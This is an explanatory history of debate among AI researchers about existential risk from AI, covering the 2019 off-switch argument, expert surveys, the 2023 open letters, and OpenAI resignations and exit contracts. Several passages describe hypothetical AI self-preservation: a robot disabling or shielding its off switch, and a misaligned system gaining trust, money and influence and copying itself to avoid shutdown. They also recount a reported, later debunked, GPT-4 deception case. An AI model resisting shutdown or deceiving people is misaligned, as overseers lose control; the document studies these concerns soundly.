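Zador and LeCun objected to the set-up. Zador pointed out that attacking people is risky because they may retaliate. If retaliation would stop the robot with probability *r*, pressing the button is worthwhile only when *r* is less than *p*. LeCun said that designers would add safeguards to the objective. A large enough penalty for harming people would indeed outweigh any gain in coffee.

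Both changes fix the toy model but are less convincing for the machine Bostrom described. Retaliation would do little to deter a machine that could overpower people. Zador replied that an all-powerful robot would not need to kill anyone, because it could put a force field around its off switch. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off was one of the things he wanted to avoid. Penalties would require designers to think of everything the machine must not damage. Richard Mallah, another participant, said there were too many such caveats to write down and that companies had strong reasons to sell AI before getting it right.

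LeCun repeated his comparison with cars and brakes, and added that people could correct an objective when problems appeared, as they amend laws. He said Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell thought this proved his own point, because the company had given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people. The example supports both of them, since Facebook's engineers made the mistake and were able to correct it, but their software had no means of resisting the correction.

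LeCun also claimed that a machine built solely to stop a rogue one would win every time if it had similar computing power, because specialised machines always beat general ones. He gave no evidence that this would hold outside narrow tasks. He said the debate amounted to "arguing about the sex of angels" until somebody had a hint of a design for an intelligent autonomous machine.

Bengio chaired the discussion and took a position between the two. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be content with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not. That figure was only an illustration, but it would put LeCun's estimate of the risk at 0.1%, a fiftieth of the 2016 survey's median. Bengio found it hard to rule out that an AI might one day foil attempts to give it safe objectives, and he wanted more research. He also thought such machines were "not for tomorrow" and worried that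 greedy people or powerful companies would misuse AI well before then.

Russell set out his remedy that autumn in a book, *Human Compatible*. He argued that machines should be unsure what people want and learn it from their behaviour, instead of having fixed objectives. Suppose a robot estimates that its plan has a 70% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 30% chance of being worth minus 20. Acting at once is worth 1 on average (7 minus 6). If the owner knows which case is true and will switch the robot off only in the bad one, waiting for the owner's decision is worth 7 on average. The robot therefore has a reason to leave its off switch alone. That reason weakens if the owner often judges badly, and disappears if the robot becomes certain what the owner wants.

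In the Facebook thread, Russell told the others to "check the textbook" if they doubted that the field assumed fixed objectives. He had co-written the textbook, so he was criticising a method he had helped to teach.

### A second survey, published late

The same autumn, a team that again included Dafoe surveyed machine learning researchers, and reported the results in *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022). The team wrote to all 2,652 authors from the 2018 meetings of the same two conferences, and 524 (20%) replied. It also wrote again to the 352 respondents from 2016, and 84 replied. Across both groups, 373 people answered the question about long-run impact, which offered the same five outcomes as before. The median for "extremely bad" was 2%, down from 5%.

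This does not clearly show that researchers had become less worried. Most respondents saw a new definition, under which machines had to outdo the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. Such machines are less capable than ones that do everything better than people, so they may seem less dangerous. Yet overall ratings did not differ significantly between respondents who saw the old definition and those who saw the new one. Zhang and colleagues scored all the answers from −2 for extremely bad to +2 for extremely good and got 0.59, against 0.52 in 2016, a difference that could be due to chance. The average probability of an extremely bad outcome was 7%, compared with 9% in 2016.

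About one in nine respondents assigned a 100% probability to good outcomes. Respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work at universities, so the survey represents opinion inside companies less well.

### Safety specialists in 2021

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its pessimism about AI, sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk. He asked how likely the future was to be drastically less valuable than it could have been, first because humanity did too little technical safety research, and second because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. Forty-four people (38%) answered, and the median answers were 20% for the first question and 30% for the second.

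| Affiliation given | Answers | Median, first question | Median, second question | Range, second question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 5 | 80% | 70% | 66–98% |
| OpenAI | 6 | 12.5% | 26% | 2–30% |
| Future of Humanity Institute (Bostrom's group at Oxford) | 10 | 10% | 15% | 10–56% |
| Russell's centre, or elsewhere at Berkeley | 2 | 39% | 39% | 15–63% |
| Open Philanthropy (a funder of safety research) | 4 | 17.5% | 42.5% | 6–50% |
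| None given | 17* | 20% | 35% | 3–95% |

*One of these 17 gave only ranges, which the medians leave out.

These figures do not represent AI researchers in general, because Bensinger chose people who worked on the risk, and people seldom take up that work if they think the risk is negligible. Some were strategists or grant-makers who did no technical work on AI. The groups are also tiny, and their answers differ so much that the overall median depends on how many people in each replied. No respondent listed DeepMind as an affiliation, though Bensinger had sent the survey there too.

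A survey from August 2020 shows how much such details matter. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* describes how 135 safety and governance researchers were invited and 75 answered. Their median estimate of an existential catastrophe due to AI was 10%, even though the question covered misuse as well as accidents. Only one of the 43 people who named an employer worked at MIRI, compared with five of 27 in Bensinger's survey. The survey also offered fourteen answers below 10% and two above 90%, which Bensinger thought made low answers look normal.

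Bensinger found less worry than he had expected. He had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five organisations would give a probability above 10% on the first question, but 58% of the relevant respondents did.

Bensinger's results were still higher than most estimates that people in this small community had given publicly, and readers discussed why. Bensinger suggested that calling a risk small but worth attention makes someone sound like a sober scientist, while calling it large makes them sound like a crank. One reader admitted to giving lower odds than usual of advanced AI arriving soon when talking to people who might be put off by high ones. This is a first-hand report of preference falsification, but it comes from one person and concerns timing, not risk. Another reader objected that earlier anonymous surveys had also produced lower figures, which social pressure could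 not easily explain.

### The view from the newspapers

By 2021, someone who followed AI in the press could have seen Etzioni's headline, LeCun and Zador's article, celebrity names under the Asilomar Principles, and Russell's warnings. Russell had told Vanity Fair that people had explained the coffee problem to LeCun "in very simple terms". They would probably have concluded that a few researchers were worried, other famous ones found the worry silly, and most of the field gave it no thought.

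The surveys support part of that picture. Respondents on the whole expected more good than harm and thought machines that could do everything were decades away. In 2016 most also ranked Russell's problem below other work. But at least half of the 2016 respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more, so LeCun was not typical of them, and the reader would have been wrong to assume that the silent majority saw no danger. Of the large surveys, though, only the 2016 one had its results on this question in print. Zhang and colleagues did not publish theirs until June 2022, and Bensinger posted his on a forum that few outsiders read.

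### The 2022 survey

AI Impacts ran the survey again in the summer of 2022. According to its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), it wrote to about 4,271 authors from the 2021 meetings and received 738 responses, some of them partial. AI Impacts promised in the questionnaire to keep answers anonymous in the published data. It asked the same long-run question as in 2016.

| | 2016 | 2019 | 2022 |
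|---|---|---|---|
| Conference authors contacted | 1,634 | 2,652 | about 4,271 |
| Replies | 352 (21%) | 524 (20%) | 738 (17%) |
| Median, extremely good | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Median, on balance good | 25% | 27% | 20% |
| Median, more or less neutral | 20% | 16% | 15% |
| Median, on balance bad | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Median, extremely bad | 5% | 2% | 5% |
| Mean, extremely bad | 9% | 7% | 14% |
| Russell's problem at least moderately important | 70% | not reported | 82% |
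| Work on it now at least as valuable as other AI problems | 36% | not reported | 60% |
| Society should give safety research higher priority | 49% | not reported | 69% |

The median for "extremely bad" was 5% again, but answers varied widely. A quarter of respondents answered 0%, and 48% answered 10% or more. The mean had risen by half since 2016. Opinion shifted more on whether the problem deserved work now, with the share who ranked it among the most important in the field rising from 5% to 21%. Some of this may be due to new respondents, since most of those surveyed in 2022 had not taken part in 2016. AI Impacts stopped accepting answers on 3 August, almost four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the publicity that followed cannot explain the shift.

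Grace had come to think "extremely bad" was too vague, as she explains in AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, and added two questions about extinction that the survey repeated in 2023. The median answers, the same in both years, were 5% for AI advances in general and 10% for "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". AI Impacts suggested that the narrower danger might have received the higher figure by chance, or because people tend to find a specific story more believable than a general one. Neither question asked respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist, so these answers are closer to a p(doom) than the older 5%.

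Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that critics later suggested the group's funders had influenced how it framed such questions. In 2022, though, few people outside the field seem to have noticed the survey. AI Impacts published the results that August and later listed ten notable citations of them. Nine came from news outlets in 2023, including five from The New York Times.

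## 2023: prominent researchers change their public position

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. By the end of May 2023, Hinton and Bengio had both signed a public warning that AI might cause human extinction. LeCun, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award with them for work on deep learning, disagreed. All three had seen the same systems, so new technology alone cannot explain what each of them said.

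### The pause letter

The year's first big open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), is dated 22 March. Its signers asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, publicly and in a way outsiders could verify. Developers and independent experts would use the pause to write shared safety rules. If the laboratories didn't agree quickly, the signers wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Nine days later, in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), FLI explained that it was not asking anyone to stop all AI research or withdraw existing products.

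The letter went much further than FLI's 2015 letter but still did not mention extinction. Its signers asked whether people should let machines spread propaganda, take over every job, replace humans or escape their control. Signers had to agree only on the remedy, so both people who worried only about propaganda and people who expected everyone to die could sign.

Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signers on 29 March, including Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the heads of two smaller AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. FLI now counts 31,810 signers. Russell, Bengio and Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of language models, also signed. The Decoder found three DeepMind researchers on the early list and nobody from OpenAI. According to an Associated Press report carried by Cheddar, leaders at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google did not sign and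 rejected a voluntary pause.

Bengio explained his signature in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, a post on his website. He wrote that he probably would not have signed a year earlier, and that ChatGPT had pushed companies into a race that put cautious ones at a disadvantage. He thought people were likely to misuse such systems, for instance to manipulate voters, and called this "very dangerous". Extinction was not yet his main subject. He said it would be technically wrong to claim that GPT-4 would become autonomous and threaten humanity, and he distanced himself from "long-termism", a school of thought that gives great weight to the far future, because harm to people alive today was more tangible.

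### Hinton leaves Google

Hinton did not sign the pause letter. In March, while he was still a vice president at Google, CBS News asked him how likely AI was to wipe out humanity. He answered, "It's not inconceivable. That's all I'll say," according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*.

On 1 May, The New York Times reported that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google. Hinton wrote on Twitter that he left so he could talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google", and that Google had acted very responsibly, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Google AI pioneer says he quit to speak freely about technology's 'dangers'*. Hinton, who was 75, also gave his age as a reason, Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*.

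Geoffrey Hinton said that working for Google had affected what he felt able to say, and he spoke more often and more bluntly after he left. But he had raised the possibility of extinction on television while Google still employed him, and he had changed his mind about the technology in the same few months. Comparing his remarks before and after 1 May therefore cannot separate the effect of leaving from the effect of his new belief. His absence from the pause letter is not good evidence of enforced silence either, because he thought stopping AI development was impossible. He had never called for it to stop, and after leaving he complained about headlines to the contrary. He wanted as much effort to go into preventing bad outcomes as into building the systems.

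Hinton said he used to think that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, or even longer, but now thought 5 to 20 years more likely. His account of his earlier view is consistent with what he told The New Yorker in 2015, when he said he did not expect human-level AI before 2070.

Geoffrey Hinton changed his view partly because a language model could explain a joke. For years he had told people that it would be a long time before AI could explain why a joke is funny, and he treated this as a litmus test. A few months before he left Google, he made up a joke and gave it to PaLM, one of the company's language models, which explained it clearly. One joke is weak evidence about when machines will become more intelligent than people, but it is slightly better than a general impression because Hinton had chosen the test before he saw the result.

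His other reasons came from comparing the models with brains. Hinton had long assumed that software would have to become much more complex, closer to a brain, before it became much more capable. A human brain has roughly 100 trillion connections between neurons, according to TIME. Language models had far fewer, yet Hinton told a conference in early May that they held about a thousand times as much knowledge as any one person. Taken literally, his figure implies that a model with one hundredth of the brain's connections would hold 100,000 times as much knowledge per connection. But the comparison counts only knowledge that people write down, and much of what brains store is unwritten, such as how it feels to handle a knife.

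Hinton also pointed out that identical copies of a model can share what they learn. If a thousand copies are each trained on different books, each can pass the changes to its connection strengths to all the others, because their connections match one for one. By contrast, a physicist has to spend years teaching someone quantum mechanics.

To explain why a smarter machine would do harm, Hinton relied on Bostrom's argument about why capable machines would seek control. He also repeated his 2015 remark that less intelligent things rarely control more intelligent ones. He had changed his mind more about how soon the danger would arrive than about the danger itself.

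### Bengio's change of mind

Bengio's change is easier to follow because he wrote down his reasons several times during the year. A commenter on V_V's *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks* (2016) had grouped him with LeCun as someone who thought advanced AI was far from imminent but approved of people thinking about the long term. In 2019 he read a draft of Russell's *Human Compatible*. He later recalled in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* that he had understood its argument intellectually but thought it would matter only in the distant future.

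When ChatGPT came out, Bengio looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two he was more impressed than he had expected, because the system had largely mastered language and usually at least appeared to reason. GPT-4 then reasoned noticeably better. He thought this improvement probably came from more computing power and more or better data, not from a new design principle.

GPT-4's improvement over earlier models mattered to Yoshua Bengio because he had argued in his own papers that neural networks lacked an ingredient for slow, deliberate thought. If extra computing power had closed part of that gap, the rest might also be smaller than he had believed. This inference was reasonable, but OpenAI had not published GPT-4's design, so Bengio was partly guessing at the cause of the improvement. He had spent over two years on a method he hoped would close the gap, and he knew others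 were trying too. He still thought an ingredient was missing, as did Yann LeCun, while Geoffrey Hinton thought the necessary ones were probably already known.

| | Earlier estimate of when AI would match or surpass people | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton | Not before 2070 (said in 2015); 30 to 50 years or longer (recalled in May 2023) | 5 to 20 years (May 2023) |
| Bengio | A few decades to a century (recalled in July 2023); decades to centuries (recalled in August 2023) | A few years to a couple of decades (July 2023); 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence (August 2023) |

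Bengio quantified Hinton's point about sharing. Speech carries about 39 bits of information per second. At that rate, a person would need about 13,000 years to read aloud the connection strengths of a model with a trillion connections, each stored in 16 bits. A link that carries 100 gigabits per second could copy them in under three minutes. Bengio concluded that a machine built on the same principles as human intelligence would automatically be superhuman. That conclusion seems hasty, since copying helps only once a machine has learned something worth copying, but the difference in speed suggests that the step from human level to well beyond it could be short.

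On 25 July, Bengio (2023) told a United States Senate subcommittee, in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, that giving an AI a goal is like writing a contract. Nobody can list every circumstance in advance, so the other party can follow a contract's wording while defeating its purpose. Lawyers usually close a loophole after someone has used it. Bengio worried that people might get only a few chances to close loopholes in the goal of a machine more capable than they are, especially if that goal gave it a reason not to be switched off. He also warned about misuse, since anyone who can type instructions can replace a harmless goal with a malicious one.

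Bengio told TIME that he and Hinton had reached very similar conclusions without talking to each other. If so, their agreement is somewhat stronger evidence than one opinion but weaker than two fully independent ones, because they had worked in the same tradition for decades and Bengio credits the argument about digital hardware to a talk Hinton gave in May. Bengio also thought there were psychological reasons why he had not faced the question sooner. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, which he posted in June 2023, he wrote that he would really like someone to convince him there was no need to worry.

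### One sentence about extinction

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety released the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence in which the signers place the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center wrote in its introduction that it can be "difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks, and that it meant the short statement to overcome this obstacle. It also wanted people who took the risk seriously to know that others did too.

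Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, gave Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, another reason for keeping the statement to 22 words. He said that people who agreed about the danger disagreed about its exact form and about what to do, and that a list of 30 proposals would have diluted the message. The Center first showed the statement to a few famous researchers, including Hinton. It then reached the big laboratories, where some employees signed, and hesitant employees could see that the most respected people in the field had already done so. Roose counted more than 350 signers on the day of release.

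"Pause Giant AI Experiments", an open letter published in March 2023, called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, but said little about how severe the harm could be. The "Statement on AI Risk", published that May, named extinction as a risk but proposed no specific measures. Geoffrey Hinton and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed only the May statement.

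| | Pause letter, March | Extinction statement, May |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio, Russell, Mostaque | Signed | Signed |
| Musk | Signed | Not among the first signers |
| Hinton | Did not sign | Signed |
| Sam Altman (head of OpenAI), Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind), Dario Amodei (Anthropic) | Did not sign | Signed |
| Kevin Scott and Eric Horvitz (Microsoft's chief technology and science officers) | Did not sign | Signed |
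| LeCun, Ng, Melanie Mitchell, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender | Did not sign | Did not sign |

The heads of three frontier companies did not sign the letter calling for a six-month pause, which would have restricted their companies' work, but they did sign the later statement, which committed them to nothing. They may also have thought that a pause would do no good. Altman and two colleagues had proposed an international agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. If governments ever created it, it would be a far bigger change than a pause. The signatures alone don't show whether the three were influenced more by the restrictions or by doubts that a pause would help.

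The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) notes that no leaders from Meta, LeCun's employer, had signed, and CIO Dive found no signatories from Amazon or from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. Academic signatories included Russell, his textbook co-author Peter Norvig, and professors at Chinese universities. The press release also describes the coalition as "establishing" extinction risk as one of the world's most important problems, but the signatures show only that many eminent people think it is.

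Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced such concerns only in private. The most famous of them had already voiced these concerns publicly, and the Center persuaded them to do so together. The campaign group ControlAI has collected dated quotations, though it naturally picks alarming ones. In February 2015 Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Amodei said in 2017 that he could see no reason in principle why AI could not destroy humanity. Legg, who also signed in May, had said in 2011 that the chance of human extinction within a year of something like human-level AI was "maybe 5%, maybe 50%".

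Hendrycks may have been right about less prominent researchers. David Krueger of the University of Cambridge, who helped to organise the statement, told the Associated Press that people used to mock him for worrying about extinction. He said scientists hesitated to speak up because they did not want to seem to claim that AI was conscious or magical. Hendrycks also told Roose that even people in AI wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers". The median of 5% in the 2022 survey makes it plausible that worry was common, but researchers were not asked to guess their colleagues' answers, so the survey does not show whether they underestimated how many others were worried.

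### The objection from present harms

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Bender, Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, was the first source that FLI cited in the pause letter. The four used "stochastic parrots" to describe language models, which they said stitch together likely sequences of words without understanding them. They were unhappy that the letter used their work as support. Mitchell, a former Google researcher who had moved to Hugging Face, told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that the letter took many questionable ideas for granted. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she said. She also thought the phrase "more powerful than GPT-4" was unclear.

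In a joint reply that week, the four wrote that AI was already causing harm and that identifiable companies were responsible. They said firms were taking people's writing and pictures without permission, relying on badly paid workers, filling the internet with synthetic text that repeated old prejudices, and concentrating power in a few hands. They also objected that if a regulator treats a future "digital mind" as the thing to fear, the company that deployed a biased system last year escapes responsibility, and its executives may even be invited to advise on the danger.

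Hendrycks answered a version of this objection in May. He said society could manage the "urgent, ongoing harms" while starting to address possible catastrophes, and compared the signers to nuclear scientists who urged caution in the 1930s, before anyone had built a bomb. Bengio, who had worked on discrimination by AI systems for years, also wanted to deal with both. These replies show that doing both is possible, but the critics claimed that in practice warnings about extinction would crowd out present problems. Neither side offered measurements. The pause letter is some evidence against the critics, because its signers also asked for independent audits, labels on synthetic content and legal liability for harm, all of which would help with present problems. The objection applies more strongly to the extinction statement, which has no proposals.

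Ng had changed his argument since his joke about Mars in 2015, when he relied mainly on the danger being centuries away. In April 2023 he and LeCun held an online discussion against the pause. After the May statement he wrote on Twitter that he did not see how AI could cause extinction, and that it would help people survive pandemics, climate change and asteroids, so they should develop it faster. He now asked for a believable mechanism and pointed out that delay also harms people, for instance patients who would have lived if a drug had arrived sooner. That justifies going faster only if AI removes more risk than it adds, which was the matter in dispute.

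Richard Sutton, who had warned in 2015 against making "superintelligent slaves", rejected the alarm on different grounds. ControlAI quotes him as saying in September 2023 that people should prepare for, but not fear, "the inevitable succession from humanity to AI". He seems to have expected roughly the same outcome as Hinton but not to have considered it a disaster.

### The Munk Debate

On 22 June, Bengio and Tegmark debated LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute (not to be confused with Margaret Mitchell), before a sold-out hall in Toronto on whether AI research and development "poses an existential threat" (Munk Debates, *Munk Dialogue on AI*, 2023). The Hub, a Canadian news site, interviewed all four beforehand.

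Melanie Mitchell argued that AI systems were much weaker than people thought. Newspapers had reported that GPT-4 hired a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, and lied to the worker about why. Mitchell investigated and found that a person had typed everything in and had suggested using a hired worker, and that GPT-4 had no access to the web. Bengio's Senate testimony a month later still linked to a news report of the story. Mitchell also argued that language models have no desires and no experience of the world, and that people project minds onto anything that talks. She thought bad actors were the only plausible danger, and that a modern society's many layers of institutions and technology would absorb the harm they caused. She also said that claiming AI could destroy humanity was great marketing.

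LeCun agreed that machines would one day surpass people, but said that they would not appear suddenly. Engineers would start with systems considerably less intelligent than people, test them in isolation and improve them step by step, as they had done with jet engines. Nobody could have made a turbojet safe in 1930, he said, because nobody had built one. If the machines could not be made safe, people would not build them, just as they had given up on nuclear-powered cars. He also argued that the machines would not want power. Chimpanzees seek dominance, he said, because evolution made them social animals with a hierarchy, while orangutans have no such desire. He said that if criminals used powerful AI, the far more numerous good people would have better AI.

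Bengio answered LeCun's orangutan comparison with instrumental convergence, the argument Russell had pressed on LeCun in 2019 that a machine with no instinct for dominance can still have a reason to stay switched on. LeCun's comparison shows that intelligence does not bring an animal's drives with it, but Bengio's argument was about plans, not drives. On misuse, LeCun gave the example of social media companies, which use AI to remove terrorist propaganda. A 99% success rate is good enough for a propaganda filter but may not be for a defence against engineered viruses.

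Bengio and LeCun disagreed most sharply about whether developers would stop in time. Tegmark said that companies under commercial pressure had already ignored the old advice not to connect powerful systems to the internet or teach them to write code. Hinton had made a similar point in May when he said that nobody could stop Google from competing with Microsoft. The nuclear car is a weak precedent for developers stopping, because no company was earning billions from it when people gave it up.

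LeCun also said that language models like ChatGPT were "intrinsically unsafe", and would still be so even if making them bigger produced human-level intelligence, which he did not expect. He bet that better designs would replace them by mid-2028. He had thought of a safer design, but acknowledged that nobody had built it and that he did not know if it would work. He still ended by saying that he had a solution and was not worried. His confidence depended on a forecast about language models and an untested idea, as well as on his trust in engineers.

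Bengio and LeCun seem to have disagreed less about when human-level AI might arrive than one might expect. Bengio told the Senate that he, Hinton and LeCun all now thought it plausible within a few years to a couple of decades. LeCun's view here is as Bengio reported it, since LeCun gave no date in his interview and said only that machines would not take over "anytime soon". If Bengio's account is accurate, shorter timelines can explain why he and Hinton spoke up when they did, but not why LeCun did not join them.

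In *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, Karl von Wendt (2023) tabulated the four positions and admitted to being heavily biased towards Bengio and Tegmark. By his account, Tegmark put the risk above 10%, and LeCun thought it was as small as the risk of an asteroid wiping people out, which Tegmark put at one in 100 million. The median in the 2022 survey was 5%, five million times as high. Von Wendt first gave Bengio's estimate as 10% to 50%. According to a correction beneath the post, evidently from Bengio, that range was for the chance of superhuman AI, not of catastrophe, and came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop.

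Before the Munk Debate 67% of the audience agreed with the motion, and afterwards 64% did. The Hub's *AI poses an existential threat, according to Munk Debates crowd* (2023) reported that only 3% had changed their opinions, but that is the net change. The result would be the same if 10% of the audience had moved against the motion and 7% towards it. The voting system also failed at the end, so the organisers collected the second vote by email, and some people may not have replied.

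### A paper with senior Chinese researchers

Hinton told an interviewer in May that he perhaps should talk to Chinese scientists, and thought of emailing Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University in Beijing. In October Bengio, Hinton, Yao and 21 colleagues published "Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress". The paper described how a catastrophe might happen and what to do about it, which the one-sentence statement had not done.

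"Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress" warned that companies were building systems that could plan and act on their own, and that nobody knew how to make such systems reliably pursue what people want. The paper said a system with the wrong goal might win people's trust, acquire money, influence officials and copy itself to other computers so that nobody could shut it down. It also discussed injustice, mass surveillance and automated warfare, which partly addressed the objections of critics of the earlier letters. It asked companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. It called on governments to register the largest models, protect whistleblowers, and be ready to license development or pause it if dangerous abilities appeared.

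Several of the co-authors had already backed the May statement, including Russell, Krueger, Dawn Song (a computer security researcher at Berkeley) and Ya-Qin Zhang (a Tsinghua professor and former president of Baidu). Yao was the most eminent of the four Chinese co-authors, who also included Zhang and the policy scholars Xue Lan and Gao Qiqi. A common argument against slowing down was that China would carry on regardless, and Hinton had cited competition between the United States and China as a reason development would continue. The four academics' participation made it harder to present the worry as purely Western, although they did not speak for the Chinese government or Chinese companies. Science published a revised version of the paper in May 2024 as "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress".

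## 2024 and 2025: resignations, secrecy contracts and company language

Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, left the company in the same week of May 2024. They had led its "superalignment" team, which OpenAI set up in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI far more capable than themselves. Leike criticised the company and Sutskever did not, but silence from former OpenAI staff is hard to interpret because of a contract that a reporter exposed that week.

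### Who left OpenAI and what they said

Leike explained his resignation on X. He had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities for some time, and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", according to Goldman and Kahn's *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (2024). The Decoder reports that he also said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had at times fought for computing power.

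The remark about computing power is the most informative part of the thread because it can be compared with OpenAI's public pledge to give the team 20% of its computing resources. The company dissolved the team almost as soon as the two leaders left. Lawfare concludes that OpenAI was probably no longer taking catastrophic risk seriously, but Leike's complaint was narrower. Managers who sincerely believe in the danger can still put products ahead of safety work if they also want to release the next model before a competitor does.

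Sutskever had not publicly criticised OpenAI's approach to safety by January 2025, according to Fortune (2025). Yet he was reportedly a driving force behind the board's brief removal of Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. If so, he presumably had complaints, though not necessarily about safety.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, had quit in April. That August he and William Saunders, who had led work on understanding the inner workings of models, wrote to California's governor and legislative leaders. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024), they said they had resigned because they "lost trust" that the company would develop its systems safely, honestly and responsibly. Kokotajlo also told Fortune (2024) that nearly half the staff who had once focused on long-term risks were gone. Fortune named eight more people who had left, including a co-founder, John Schulman.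 Kokotajlo's figure is one former employee's estimate, and the list of departures doesn't show why each person left. Steven Adler, whose exit became news the following January, said AI laboratories were taking a risky gamble with humanity.

### How the exit agreements worked

On 17 May 2024, the day of Leike's thread, Willison (2024) quoted a report by Kelsey Piper of Vox, who had seen the agreement that OpenAI gave to departing staff. OpenAI paid employees partly in equity, a stake in the company that "vests" once they have worked long enough to earn it. People normally consider vested equity their own.

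The agreement had a lifelong non-disparagement clause and a non-disclosure clause so broad that signers broke it by admitting it existed. Anyone who refused to sign or who broke the terms could lose all their vested equity, which Piper thought was likely worth millions of dollars.

OpenAI was threatening to take away pay that people had already earned, whereas an employer that offers extra severance for silence leaves those who refuse no worse off. Even a modest chance of losing earned pay would strongly deter people from speaking out. If someone had $2 million in vested equity and saw a 10% chance that the company would cancel it if they spoke out, their expected loss would be $200,000.

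The secrecy also meant that colleagues and reporters who saw people leave without complaint could not know that a contract might be the reason, so they could easily take the silence for contentment. This can lead to pluralistic ignorance, in which people wrongly assume that few others share their concerns, even if only some of those who stayed silent had anything to say.

Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the provision should never have been in any document. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes him as adding, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Getahun's *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements* also reports him saying that the company never used the policy. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the company never has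 to cancel anything if everyone who leaves signs the agreement and keeps quiet. Piper then published documents with Altman's signature that gave the company broad power over employees' equity. He may have signed them without reading them closely, but they make his account harder to accept.

On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not cancel any, whether or not they had signed. It was also releasing most of them from their non-disparagement clauses, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). The release covered one-sided agreements, so people with mutual non-disparagement agreements apparently remained bound, and outsiders still could not tell who they were.

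The episode shows that OpenAI had a strong means of suppressing criticism, but not how much criticism it suppressed.

### A right to warn

Twelve days after OpenAI's message, thirteen current and former employees of frontier companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Seven signed by name, including Jacob Hilton, Kokotajlo and Ramana Kumar, and six signed anonymously.

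| Affiliation | Named | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, current | 0 | 4 |
| OpenAI, former | 5 | 2 |
| Google DeepMind, current | 1 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind, former | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 7 | 6 |

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of any company to sign by name. Carroll Wainwright, who had written when Leike left that nobody pushed harder to make advanced AI safe, signed as a former OpenAI employee. All four current OpenAI employees who signed stayed anonymous. The company had just dropped its threat to the equity of departing employees, but those who stayed could still fear losing their jobs or being passed over for promotion. The signers wrote that some of them "reasonably fear various forms of retaliation".

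The signers listed risks that ranged from deeper inequality to a loss of control that could end in human extinction. Their main argument was that companies know far more than outsiders about what their systems can do and how well the safeguards work, but have few obligations to share that information. Employees are therefore among the few people who can hold the companies to account, but confidentiality agreements stop them from speaking. Ordinary whistleblower laws offer little help because they mostly protect people who report illegal acts. If no law requires a company to hold back a model whose test results alarm its own staff, employees have no illegal act to report when the company releases it.

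The signers asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. Make or enforce no agreement that forbids criticism over risks, and don't punish such criticism by withholding vested equity or other earned benefits.
2. Provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. Support open criticism, including to the public, as long as employees protect trade secrets.
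4. Don't retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth is the hardest for a company to accept, because an employee would have to judge when the other processes had failed, and competitors could read anything made public. To limit these risks, the signers agreed that people should first use an adequate anonymous process, once one existed, and should not release confidential details unnecessarily. California's Silenced No More Act had already set a partial precedent by letting workers talk about discrimination and harassment even if they have signed a non-disclosure agreement (The Markup, 2024).

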